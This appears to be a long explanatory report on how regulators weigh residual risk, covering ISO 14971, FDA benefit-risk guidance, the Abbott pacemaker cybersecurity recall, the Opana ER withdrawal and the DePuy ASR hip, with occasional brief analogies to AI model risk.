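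Suppose the pump company can't make the motor safe by design and fits a sensor that catches nine out of ten faults. The risk falls to one in a million, which meets the limit. The company has to check that the sensor works and doesn't create a new danger, such as cutting off a patient's drug by mistake. It then compares the residual risk with its criteria. If a risk is still too high and the company can't reduce it further, a benefit-risk analysis may justify it. The Sapien's risk of stroke was of this kind.

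After judging the risks one by one, the company judges them together. If the pump has 30 faults that each kill one patient in a million, the total is 30 in a million, even though every fault meets the limit. ISO requires the company to define in advance how it will evaluate this overall residual risk, and the criteria can differ from those for single risks. The evaluation can include a comparison with similar devices already on sale.

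The company must then tell users about any residual risks. European law also requires this, according to *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* by BSI, a British organisation that certifies devices. Telling people about a danger is different from reducing it. The *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), by a group of European certifiers called the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, explains that an instruction may count as a safety measure if it tells the user how to avoid a hazardous situation. An instruction to check the dose before starting a pump could count, but a warning that the pump may cause an overdose could not, because it doesn't tell the user how to prevent one.

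The manufacturer records the results of all these steps in a risk management file, including each hazard, the estimated risk, the controls and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer checks that it has carried out the plan, and afterwards it must collect information that could change its conclusions. An outsider can use the file to trace a decision back to the assumption behind it, but not to confirm that the assumption was right. An engineer who misses a hazard will also leave it out of every later step.

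### How the FDA weighs benefits and risks

The FDA has to decide whether a device's benefits justify the risks that the manufacturer could not remove. Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes how the agency's reviewers do this. The first version came out in March 2012, four months after the Sapien approval.

Reviewers consider what kind of benefit a device offers, how large the benefit is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. They ask similar questions about harmful events, including complications of the procedure needed to use the device. For a diagnostic test, they also consider what happens to patients who get a wrong result. The FDA has no formula for combining the answers. Reviewers record their reasoning on a worksheet so that others can see which factors decided the case.

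Whether a device's risks are acceptable can depend on the alternatives. The FDA rejected an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital. Implanting it took two days, and the remaining day saved did not justify the risk of surgery when similar devices needed no implant. The FDA also warns that a device that was worth its risks when it was the only treatment may no longer be once a better treatment is available.

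The FDA treats uncertainty as a separate factor. A trial may have been badly designed or too short, or its patients may differ from those who will use the device. The FDA will tolerate more uncertainty about a new technology if patients have few other options, and it can require studies after approval to settle the remaining questions. It did both with the Sapien. The risk is that patients use the device before those questions are settled.

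The FDA also considers how much risk patients will accept. People with a life-threatening disease may accept a dangerous treatment that others would refuse, and companies can submit studies of patients' preferences as evidence. The FDA calls a risk unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would take it for the probable benefit. This standard is generous because a device can meet it even if most patients would refuse the device. It is justified because each patient can still decide with a doctor whether to use the device.

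One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is harder to decide than the Sapien. A blood test is meant to show which women with a suspicious breast scan can safely delay a biopsy. In a study of 400 women, the test clears 228, of whom 225 have no cancer and three do, so 75 women correctly avoid an immediate biopsy for every cancer missed. The FDA says it might still reject the test, and would probably consult a panel first, because nobody has established how many avoided biopsies are worth one delayed cancer diagnosis. The Sapien prevented many more deaths than it added strokes, so the FDA didn't need to decide exactly how many added strokes would outweigh one prevented death.

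### Europe's stricter rule on reducing risk

The FDA asks whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk. European law also limits the reasons a manufacturer may give for leaving a risk in place, and in this respect it differs from ALARP.

The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 included ALARP. According to *14971 and AFAP*, a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, the standard treated a risk-reduction measure as economically practicable if it did not make the device "an unsound economic proposition". That test gave more weight to the manufacturer's finances than British law does.

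In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to this and other standards. European directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Commission held that this left no room for economic considerations. CEN's *SIST EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the European edition, kept ISO's text unchanged but added annexes on how it related to the directives. Under these annexes, manufacturers could not limit risk reduction because of cost, and they had to keep reducing even an acceptable risk if further measures would improve safety.

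The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group thought the Commission had misread its own law. The preamble to the main directive, from 1993, said that references to reducing risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The group also complained that "as far as possible" gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk, and could make devices too expensive for many patients. It proposed that manufacturers could stop once they met a recognised safety standard or, where none existed, the best current practice, but said they must not trade safety against "business perspectives".

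The legal argument is serious, because the preamble does mention economics. But the group's working party included employees of device makers such as Philips and Siemens, which would pay for a stricter rule, and the Commission never accepted the paper. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, set a different kind of limit on risk reduction. It says that reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. This definition doesn't mention cost, but it lets a manufacturer refuse a safety measure that would make the device less useful or more dangerous overall.

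The pump shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose the company will sell 10,000 pumps and each will give 100 treatments, a million in all. At the remaining risk of one death per million treatments, the company can expect one death. A second sensor would prevent it without affecting the treatment, but would add £2,000 to the cost of each pump, or £20 million in total. No recognised standard requires one.

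Under ALARP, with HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death and a disproportion factor of 10, the most the company would have to spend is

1 × £1.65 million × 10 = £16.5 million.

The sensor costs more than that, so the company may leave it out. The European rule, as the Commission read it, requires the company to fit the sensor because it makes the pump safer without reducing its benefit. Under either rule, the company could leave the sensor out if it often stopped the pump by mistake and harmed more patients than it saved.

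Cost may still affect patients indirectly. Suppose the 10,000 pumps would save 50 lives, but the higher price leads hospitals to buy only 8,000. The pumps would then save 40 lives, so preventing one death from a faulty pump would cause ten deaths for lack of a pump. Yet each pump sold would have a better benefit-risk ratio than before. The European definition works well for judging a single device, but it can leave out the patients who never receive one. But manufacturers may also exaggerate this effect to avoid spending money on safety, and an inspector would find it hard to check a forecast of lost sales.

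### Guidance on machine learning

ISO 14971 also covers software that qualifies as a medical device. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning, in a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

NSF, a certification organisation, praises the specification for dealing with some difficult questions. The specification includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from software that supports a human decision to software that acts by itself and keeps learning. It also treats occasional retraining and continuous learning as different kinds of change, each with its own consequences for risk. But NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models are a product of machine learning.

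The main standard, ISO 14971, still applies despite the exclusion, but a company that builds a language model into a diagnostic tool has no specialised ISO guidance for the part of the tool whose behaviour is hardest to predict. One plausible reason for the exclusion is that language models can respond to almost any request, which makes it difficult to list the hazardous situations in advance.

### What the method depends on

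Both ISO's process and the FDA's judgement start from a defined intended use. The Sapien's benefits outweighed its risks for people with a particular heart condition who could not have surgery, and Leon and colleagues warned that their results "cannot be extrapolated to other patients". The same stroke risk might have been unacceptable for people who could survive an operation, because their alternative was surgery rather than a 50% chance of dying within a year.

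The method also depends on evidence about what happens to people with and without the device. The FDA generally considers only benefits and risks with scientific support, not theoretical ones. This works well for common harms, but even a good trial can miss rare ones. If the Sapien had a hidden defect that killed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such death among the 179 patients assigned to it would have been about 84%. Laboratory tests can fill part of this gap. Edwards tested the valve's frame through 600 million cycles without finding a crack. Engineers can run a test like that because they know what kind of stress the valve will face.

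Above all, the patients who risked a stroke also stood to live longer. They consented under pressure, since the alternative was often death, but they could decide for themselves how bad a stroke would be. Medical regulation does give some weight to effects on other people. ISO counts injuries to users and bystanders as harm, so manufacturers have to consider them, and the FDA counts it as a benefit if a diagnostic test helps to stop a disease from spreading. But a survey of patients' tolerance for risk cannot show whether a bystander, who gains nothing from the device, would accept the same risk.

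## Pacemakers that could be hacked

A medical device can also harm a patient if somebody attacks it. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) reported that the American manufacturer Abbott was recalling about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker could change how they worked. Patients kept their pacemakers but had to visit a clinic, where a doctor could update the firmware, the software built into the device. Abbott knew of no attack on any patient, and the update itself had a small risk of making a working pacemaker fail.

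### The flaws and the update

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. The recalled models also communicate by radio with equipment in the clinic and the home. Abbott had acquired their maker, St. Jude Medical, in January 2017. Researchers first raised concerns about the devices roughly a year before the recall, according to The Washington Times (2017). The public warning came from Muddy Waters, an investment firm that was betting that St. Jude's share price would fall.

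The US government advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2017) lists three flaws found by the security firm MedSec Holdings. The most serious could let an attacker send the pacemaker commands and change its settings. Another could let an attacker run down the battery, and the third exposed patient information on some models. An attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and within radio range of the patient. Researchers had demonstrated an attack in public, but the code for it was not publicly available.

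The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. In a letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), Abbott estimated from its experience of earlier updates how often this one would go wrong. The last column of the table shows each rate multiplied by 465,000.

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected number if every pacemaker is updated |
|---|---|---|
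| Old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

### Fourteen failures against an unknown number of attacks

Leaving aside the milder malfunctions, updating every pacemaker makes sense if it prevents more than 14 equally serious attacks over the remaining life of the devices, or about one for every 33,000 pacemakers. Nobody could say whether the update would prevent more or fewer than that.

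The absence of known attacks did not show how large the risk was. If attackers disabled pacemakers at an average rate of 14 per decade, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no attack in the first year. Some attacks might also go unnoticed. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, an article on the duties of device makers, describes the chance of a harmful attack as apparently low but warns that an attacker could act stealthily.

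The break-even number also depends on where the pacemaker fails. A doctor can prepare for a failure during an update, whereas an attack could happen in the street. Suppose that one in 20 failures in the clinic would be fatal, and half of all attacks would be. The 14 failures would then cause 0.7 deaths on average, and the update would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 1.4 attacks.

Some doctors thought even that many attacks were unlikely. Steven Zweibel, who directed heart rhythm treatment at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, said the hospital was not recommending the update but might change its advice if it saw evidence of a greater hacking risk. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, Zweibel spoke of one-in-a-billion odds for a patient who was doing well. He meant "extremely unlikely" and was not citing a measurement, but if those were the odds of an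 attack, the update would be about 30,000 times more likely than an attacker to disable the pacemaker.

### What the regulator advised

The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients. It recommended that they discuss the risks and benefits at the next regular visit (American Hospital Association, 2017). Abbott and its medical advisers suggested considering the device's age, the patient's wishes and how much the patient depended on pacing. For patients who could not do without pacing, they advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available.

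Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended removing the pacemakers. In January 2017 the FDA had already concluded that the health benefits of certain St. Jude heart devices outweighed their cybersecurity risks, according to Healio's *FDA* (2017). Replacing a pacemaker requires an operation, and a patient left without one again faces the danger the device was treating. The update was a much smaller intervention, and an outside security firm had verified that it reduced the flaws.

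In April 2018 the FDA gave firmer advice about Abbott's implanted defibrillators, which can shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the agency recommended an update for all eligible patients at their next regular visit or when appropriate. The update also warned patients if the battery began to drain rapidly, a fault that could be fatal. This extra benefit probably helps explain the firmer advice, since battery trouble had already led to a recall in 2016. For defibrillators that could not take the update, doctors could switch off the radio, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA safety notices.

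Doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators by November 2019. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported complications in about 130 of them (0.032%), with a rate of 0.050% for pacemakers alone. Most of the complications were only discomfort from the backup pacing, but about 16 devices required further surgery. By then, Abbott and the FDA were recommending the update for all eligible patients. The figures come from the manufacturer, but they are based on observed complications, not a forecast. They made the risk of updating much clearer but did not reduce the uncertainty about the risk of an attack.

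### Exploitability instead of probability

The ISO 14971 process calls for an estimate of the probability of harm. When nobody can make one, ISO allows a manufacturer to judge the risk by severity alone. Another common approach is to assume that the harm will happen. Both approaches are cautious, but they rank a flaw that anyone could exploit over the internet the same as an equally severe one that takes an expert standing near the patient.

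The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) accepts those methods but suggests rating exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a flaw. The manufacturer considers whether the attacker has to be close to the device, how complex the attack is, whether it needs the user's help and whether working attack code exists. The manufacturer can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

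The three pacemaker flaws scored 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1. CISA gave them the same marks for ease of attack, so their scores differed only because of their impact. Under the scoring system's formula, ease of attack contributed only about 1.6 points to the highest score, and impact contributed the other 5.9. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an attack is easy or likely. The system measures impact on data and on how a computer functions, not on a patient's health.

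The FDA wants manufacturers to assess the severity of harm to the patient separately from exploitability. Its example scale runs from negligible (temporary discomfort) through minor, serious and critical to catastrophic (death). The manufacturer can then place each flaw on a grid, with exploitability along one side and severity along the other.

The grid sorts risks into controlled and uncontrolled. A risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate safeguards leave an unacceptable risk. The FDA recommends choosing one or the other even in borderline cases. The theft of medical records does not count as patient harm here, although other laws may require manufacturers to protect them.

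One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the Abbott case. A researcher finds that an unauthorised person could reprogram an implanted heart device. The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates exploitability as moderate, but the risk is uncontrolled because the patient could die. In another example, malicious software has already infected a blood analyser, but the risk is controlled because the software cannot alter the analyser's results. The classification depends more on the harm a flaw could do to patients than on whether anyone has exploited it yet.

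### Thirty days, sixty days and the present law

Manufacturers should fix an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible, and they must normally report it to the FDA. The FDA's guidance says it does not intend to enforce this reporting rule if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies temporary protections and makes a plan to fix it.
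- Within 60 days, it tests a fix and distributes it.
- It belongs to a group that shares information about threats to medical devices.

A company that misses these time limits, often called deadlines, has to report the flaw but has not automatically broken the law. If it leaves an uncontrolled risk unfixed, the FDA may treat the device as illegal. The pacemaker update arrived about a year after the first public warnings, so fixing an implant within 60 days may be hard.

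Releasing a fix also doesn't ensure that it gets installed. By September 2019, two years after the pacemaker recall, only about a quarter of Abbott's active pacemakers and defibrillators had received the update. Some of the others probably came with the new software, but many patients still had the old version.

Congress has since made some duties binding. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, in force since March 2023, covers new applications to sell devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, and a list of the device's software components. They must also provide regular updates for known unacceptable flaws. For critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must issue a fix "as soon as possible out of cycle", though the law doesn't specify a number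 of days.

The FDA's current guidance for new devices, from February 2026, states that past data and modelling cannot give the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident. It recommends a security assessment separate from the ordinary safety assessment, giving the example of a software fault that may be acceptable if it appears occasionally by accident, but that an attacker could find a way to trigger continuously. The FDA also warns that a flaw a hired tester can exploit will probably become easier to exploit as the device ages. It asks manufacturers to record how long they take to produce a fix and, as far as they know, how long the fix takes to reach devices in use.

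### How far "foreseeable misuse" reaches

Manufacturers following ISO 14971 must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines this as using a product in a way the manufacturer did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It includes intentional and unintentional misuse, by both professionals and members of the public.

ISO's main example is a single-use device. Tests show that users understand the warning against reusing it, but some are likely to ignore it. The manufacturer has to assess the resulting risk and may need to add protections beyond the warning. The risk assessment therefore has to include predictable bad decisions, even by users who know better.

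It is less clear whether the definition covers somebody who wants to hurt the patient. ISO mentions intentional misuse, but its examples involve people trying to use the device, which a hacker with a radio is hardly doing. A related standard on usability lists sabotage as "abnormal use", according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. Sabotage could still fall under the definition, because ISO also treats the deliberate reuse of a single-use device as abnormal, yet requires manufacturers to assess it.

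The process deals with attackers more clearly through the device's weaknesses. ISO tells manufacturers to consider how a security flaw could cause a malfunction or stop a device from working. The FDA goes further and treats attacks on known flaws as reasonably foreseeable failures. Manufacturers can thus examine what an attack would do without predicting who would carry it out. The main concern is still harm from attacks on the device, whereas AI misuse usually involves a person using a working product to harm others.

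### What a score cannot settle

Rating exploitability lets a manufacturer rank flaws and start repairs before anyone is hurt. The rating would also rise at once if someone published working code for the pacemaker attack, even though the pacemakers had not changed. A new jailbreak can similarly raise the risk from an AI model.

But ease of attack is a good substitute for probability only if about the same number of people want to exploit each flaw. A difficult attack may still be likely if many capable people have a reason to attempt it. The rating also ignores how many devices are in use. The worst pacemaker flaw would have scored 7.5 whether it affected 500 patients or 465,000, even though the expected number of victims could be very different.

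The FDA lets each manufacturer decide which risks count as controlled and which as uncontrolled, so two companies might classify the same flaw differently. The grid contains no figure like the British limits on the risk of death. A company can use it to decide which flaw to repair first, but it can't be used to determine how much risk of attack society should accept after the repairs.

This becomes a practical problem when the repair is itself dangerous. The FDA says a fix should not create more risk than the original flaw. For Abbott's pacemakers, that meant comparing a 0.003% chance that the update would cause complete failure with a score of 7.5, and neither can be converted into the other. Doctors had to use their judgement, and they could adapt it to each patient because the same person faced both risks and could refuse the update. A regulator deciding on behalf of strangers would have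 to choose an acceptable level of attack risk without these advantages.

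## A painkiller withdrawn because people abused it

Opioid painkillers, unlike Abbott's pacemakers, often benefit one person and put others at risk. The patient gets the pain relief, but the tablets can harm a teenager in the same house, someone who buys them on the street, or someone who shares the buyer's needle.

In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling the opioid Opana ER because people were injecting it and spreading infections. This was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of abuse (FDA, 2017). Opana ER still relieved pain in patients who took it as prescribed, so the agency had to weigh that benefit against the harm from deliberate misuse, including harm to people who had never been prescribed it.

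### A tablet that was hard to crush

Opana ER was a slow-release tablet of oxymorphone, a strong opioid. The FDA approved it in 2006 for people who needed pain relief around the clock. Slow-release tablets hold a large dose, and people who crushed and snorted the original version could get the whole dose at once.

Demand for Opana ER grew after August 2010, when the maker of OxyContin, a rival slow-release opioid, made its tablets harder to crush. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that use of Opana ER roughly doubled over the next 18 months, offsetting about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Endo then redesigned Opana ER as well. The new tablet replaced the old one in early 2012 and contained polyethylene oxide, which made it hard to crush and turned it to gel in liquid.

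In *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017), a set of presentations to outside advisers, FDA staff describe a test of the new tablet on 38 people who snorted opioids recreationally. They rated how much they liked each drug from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Pure oxymorphone powder averaged 88, and powder from the new tablet averaged 70. The redesign seemed to make snorting less attractive, although the old tablet would have been a fairer comparison than pure powder.

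But users could still prepare the new tablet for injection. The FDA approved it in December 2011 but refused to let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent, according to the FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, criticised the approval, saying the agency already had evidence that the redesign would make intravenous abuse easier.

Endo also had a commercial reason for the change. It asked the FDA to rule that it had withdrawn the old tablet for safety reasons, which would have forced generic copies off the market. Endo expected generic competition to cut its yearly sales by up to $135 million, according to WGBH's *Dangers of Opana Opioid Painkiller Outweigh Benefits, FDA Panel Says* (2017). The FDA refused in 2013 because the data did not show that the old tablet carried a greater risk of abuse than the new one.

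### From snorting to injecting

Only about a tenth of a swallowed dose of oxymorphone reaches the bloodstream, so once snorting became difficult, people who wanted a strong effect had a reason to inject the drug instead of swallowing it.

Fields and other FDA staff looked for this shift in several data sets, including records of calls to US poison centres and surveys of people entering treatment for opioid addiction.

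| Measure | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre calls about Opana ER abuse | 290 in two years | 190 in three years |
| Calls that involved snorting or inhaling | 98 | 39 |
| Calls that involved injecting | 19 | 53 |
| Opana ER abusers entering treatment who injected it | 17.2% | 38.1% |

Calls about snorting or inhaling fell from 49 to 13 a year, while calls about injecting rose from about 10 to 18. Endo had designed the tablet to resist both snorting and injecting, but it seems to have deterred only snorting. On these figures alone, an injection would have to be more than four times as harmful as snorting for the redesign to have increased overall harm. But doctors were also prescribing less Opana ER by then, which probably explains part of the fall, and about a fifth of the calls had no record of how the person took the drug. Poison centres are also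 unlikely to hear about an infection that appears months later.

The share of users who inject a drug can rise even if nobody switches to injecting. If 60 people snort a drug and 40 inject it, and 40 of the snorters give it up, the share who inject rises from 40% to 67%. The treatment surveys help here because they also cover people who used other opioids. Among everyone surveyed, the share who had recently injected Opana ER rose from 0.8% to 1.5%, so injecting it had become more common. However, the "before" figure covers only six months.

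Endo also submitted a study of people assessed for drug problems at clinics and other sites, which shows how a changing sample can mislead. The share of people who reported abusing Opana ER rose from 0.76% to 1.00% overall, but fell from 8.5% to 6.0% in Tennessee and from 0.58% to 0.29% in the rest of the sample. The total rose because Tennessee, where abuse was far more common, went from 2% of the sample to 12%. Both declines are uncertain because another 532 people reported abusing the old tablet after the new one replaced it, and some had probably confused the two. At the 53 sites that took part throughout, the share rose from 0.65% to 1.04%. None of the study's sites was in Indiana, where the worst outbreak occurred.

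The FDA's staff saw "compelling" evidence that the redesign had moved Opana ER abusers from snorting to injecting. They were less sure that it had increased the total amount of injecting. Injection had begun to rise before the redesigned tablets came out in 2012. Afterwards, people injected generic slow-release oxymorphone, which lacked the new design, at a similar rate per tablet sold to the redesigned Opana ER.

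### The outbreak in Scott County

In 2015, HIV spread among people who shared needles to inject Opana ER in rural Scott County, in southern Indiana. Psychiatric News' *Opana ER Pulled From Market Due to Abuse-Related Disorders* reports 135 people with HIV, 114 of whom also had hepatitis C.

That summer, researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, interviewed 25 local drug users privately and 31 in groups. Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, reported that 22 of the 25 mainly injected Opana ER. So did 131 of the first 148 clients surveyed at the county's syringe programme. Some users said they had snorted the old tablets and started injecting only when the new ones made snorting impossible, and one said they would rather snort than inject.

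The new tablet's gel also led people to inject several times in one sitting, which gave the viruses more chances to spread. Other causes of the spread had little to do with the redesign. Oxymorphone wears off quickly and withdrawal is severe, so users injected several times a day. A tablet could cost $200 on the street, so friends often divided one and shared equipment.

The interviews show how the safeguard could lead someone to inject, but not how often it did, because the CDC spoke only to people who had injected drugs in the past year. The study therefore left out anyone who gave up opioids when the tablets became hard to crush, whom the safeguard may have helped.

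The redesigned tablet also caused a different kind of harm. In 2012, investigators in Tennessee studied 15 people with a blood disorder in which small clots can damage the organs. Seven of the eight patients without sepsis had injected Opana ER, compared with eight of 28 people in a comparison group. The odds of having injected it were 17.5 times as high among these patients, though with so few cases the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 166. FDA researchers later produced similar damage in guinea pigs by injecting them with the tablet's inactive ingredients. They attributed the damage mainly to polyethylene oxide, the ingredient that protected against snorting.

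### The vote and the withdrawal

In March 2017 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the benefits of the redesigned Opana ER still outweighed its risks. Eighteen voted no, eight voted yes and one abstained. One adviser, Jane Acri, said the features meant to deter abuse had "unintended consequences".

A "no" vote could mean that an adviser wanted the drug restricted rather than banned. Scott (2017), in *FDA Advisory Committees Want Restrictions on Oxymorphone Hydrochloride ER*, reported that the advisers wanted the FDA to restrict sales or end them. According to Endo, several members would have preferred to keep the drug on sale with restrictions (*Endo Releases Statement on FDA Advisory Committees' Vote Related to OPANA® ER*, American Pharmaceutical Review).

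The FDA chose the stronger course and requested withdrawal on 8 June. Endo agreed on 6 July to withdraw the product, which had sales of $158.9 million in 2016, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*. By then the redesigned tablet had been on sale for more than five years, and two years had passed since the Indiana outbreak. Public Citizen considered this far too slow. The weak data explain some of the delay, but the agency eventually acted without settling whether the redesign had increased injecting overall, because it only needed to decide whether a drug that people were injecting in this way should stay on the market.

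### Counting people who are not patients

A week after Endo's announcement, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), a report the FDA had requested in 2016. The report urged the agency to review the safety and effectiveness of all opioids. It also recommended that the FDA consider how the drugs affect families, crime and the demand for heroin, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Commenting on the recommendations, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard called for "integrating public health decision-making into all aspects of opioid review and approval".

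When the FDA weighs a product's benefits and risks, it ordinarily concentrates on the patient who uses the product as intended. Its *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), a draft framework for companies applying to sell new opioid painkillers, adds risks to "both patients and nonpatients". These risks include addiction, overdose and accidental exposure, and the people at risk include children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home.

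The framework also addresses the problem that Opana ER revealed. When a company proposes an abuse-deterrent tablet, the FDA will consider whether the tablet could lead people to inject the drug instead of snorting it, or to share equipment and spread HIV. Companies should provide evidence of how people abuse similar drugs, drawn from poison-centre calls, surveys, internet forums, interviews with users and police data. A company following this advice would test how people might respond to its safeguard as well as whether the safeguard blocks the method of abuse it targets.

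The draft is narrower than the Academies' advice because it doesn't list crime or demand for heroin among the risks. It compares a new opioid's effect on public health with that of painkillers already on sale, which is a form of marginal risk assessment. It doesn't specify how to weigh a nonpatient's infection against a patient's pain relief, so two reviewers could agree on the facts and still reach different decisions.

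The framework is not binding. The FDA's web page for the document, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is dated May 2026 and still lists it as a draft marked "Not for implementation". The agency has nevertheless used the approach. In a September 2019 briefing for advisers, the FDA (2019) wrote that it considers harm to others in the community as well as to patients when it makes decisions about opioids.

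### What patients lost

An obvious objection to the withdrawal is that pain patients lost a useful drug because other people misused it. According to a national survey that FDA staff showed the advisers, about 1.33 million Americans used some form of oxymorphone in 2015, and about 384,000 of them misused it. The other 945,000 or so, or 71%, took it only as a doctor had directed. These figures include products other than Opana ER, but they suggest that most Opana ER users did not misuse it.

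The main reply is that these patients had alternatives. *Drug Monograph*, a review on the Massachusetts government's website, describes Opana ER's pain relief as comparable to that of slow-release oxycodone and morphine. In the same survey, people misused those drugs less often, at rates of 15% for oxycodone and 10% for morphine, compared with 29% for oxymorphone. According to *Opana ER Pulled from U.S. Market* (Kaufman, 2017), Endo and the FDA also planned an orderly removal so that doctors could move patients to other treatments.

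An earlier withdrawal in Britain suggests that doctors do prescribe substitutes. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* reports that prescriptions for six other painkillers rose by 15% in total after regulators began withdrawing the painkiller co-proxamol in 2005. But prescription counts can't show whether the substitutes worked as well for each patient, and two drugs that work equally well on average may suit different people.

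The reply is persuasive for Opana ER because most patients probably lost little. It would be much weaker for a drug that was the only treatment for some kind of severe pain. The FDA would then have to decide how much suffering it could impose on patients to protect people who misused the drug, and the framework provides no way to decide that.

### Substitution to other drugs

After Opana ER was withdrawn, generic versions and fast-acting tablets of the same drug, oxymorphone, stayed on sale. This helped patients who depended on the drug, but it also left a supply for people who injected it. Similarly, when a developer withdraws an AI model, other models remain available. Iwanicki (2019), in *Lessons from Opana® ER*, concluded that the policy changes did "not seem to have impacted injection use as much as desired" and asked whether regulators should remove all oxymorphone. However, the short-term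 trends Iwanicki relied on can't separate the effect of the withdrawal from the effects of other changes in the opioid market.

Economists have studied the earlier redesigns in more detail. Graham and colleagues compared states with similar past use of OxyContin but different use of Opana ER. After Endo redesigned Opana ER in 2012, heroin deaths rose more in the states that had used more of it. They estimate that if OxyContin users had not been able to switch to Opana ER, the growth in heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to 33% smaller. The estimate assumes that the states would otherwise have followed similar trends. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021) also links the OxyContin redesign to illegal drugs and a higher overall overdose rate.

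*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes the effect on deaths, finding no significant effect on opioid deaths in cities with heavy OxyContin misuse. In those cities, sales of generic oxycodone made up for 55% to 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales. The paper does not rule out that some users moved to heroin. The studies disagree about which drugs people turned to and how many died, but all of them found that many people replaced the redesigned tablet with something else.

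None of this research covers the period after July 2017, since Graham and colleagues' data end in 2016. Any move to heroin after the withdrawal was probably smaller than the one after OxyContin's redesign, because slow-release oxymorphone made up only 5% of long-acting opioid prescriptions by 2015.

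## A hip implant that failed after approval

The FDA had only weak data on the abuse of Opana ER. Surgeons in Australia kept much better records of artificial hips in a registry, which showed in 2007 that one model, the ASR, was failing unusually often. DePuy Orthopaedics, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made the ASR, did not recall it worldwide until August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received one, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011). Stephen Graves, an orthopaedic surgeon, directed the Australian registry.

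### Clearance by similarity

Many artificial hips have a metal ball that moves in a plastic socket. The plastic slowly wears away, so younger and more active patients may need another operation early. DePuy made both surfaces of the ASR from a cobalt-chromium alloy, which in theory would hardly wear. It sold a resurfacing version, which put a metal cap on the top of the thighbone, and the ASR XL, which replaced the top of the bone.

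In some patients the metal wore quickly, shedding tiny particles that inflamed and destroyed the tissue around the joint. Cobalt and chromium also entered the blood. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, describes a British surgeon who reopened painful hips in 2007 and found the surrounding muscle destroyed.

European rules at the time let DePuy sell the hip without testing it in patients. The company relied on laboratory simulations, and BSI, the British certifier, approved the device. In the United States, the FDA treated the two versions differently. It required a clinical study of the resurfacing version because the technique was new there. Within two years, 4.9% of the ASR group had a fracture at the top of the thighbone, whereas experienced surgeons should see no more than 1% a year. DePuy withdrew its application in 2009, and the FDA never approved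 that version.

For the ASR XL, DePuy used an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) compares the ASR with earlier metal hips and parts, citing their similar design, materials and intended use. The FDA cleared the ASR XL on that basis in August 2005. A filing reproduced by Innolitics shows that DePuy later obtained clearance for larger sizes as an extension of the same product line.

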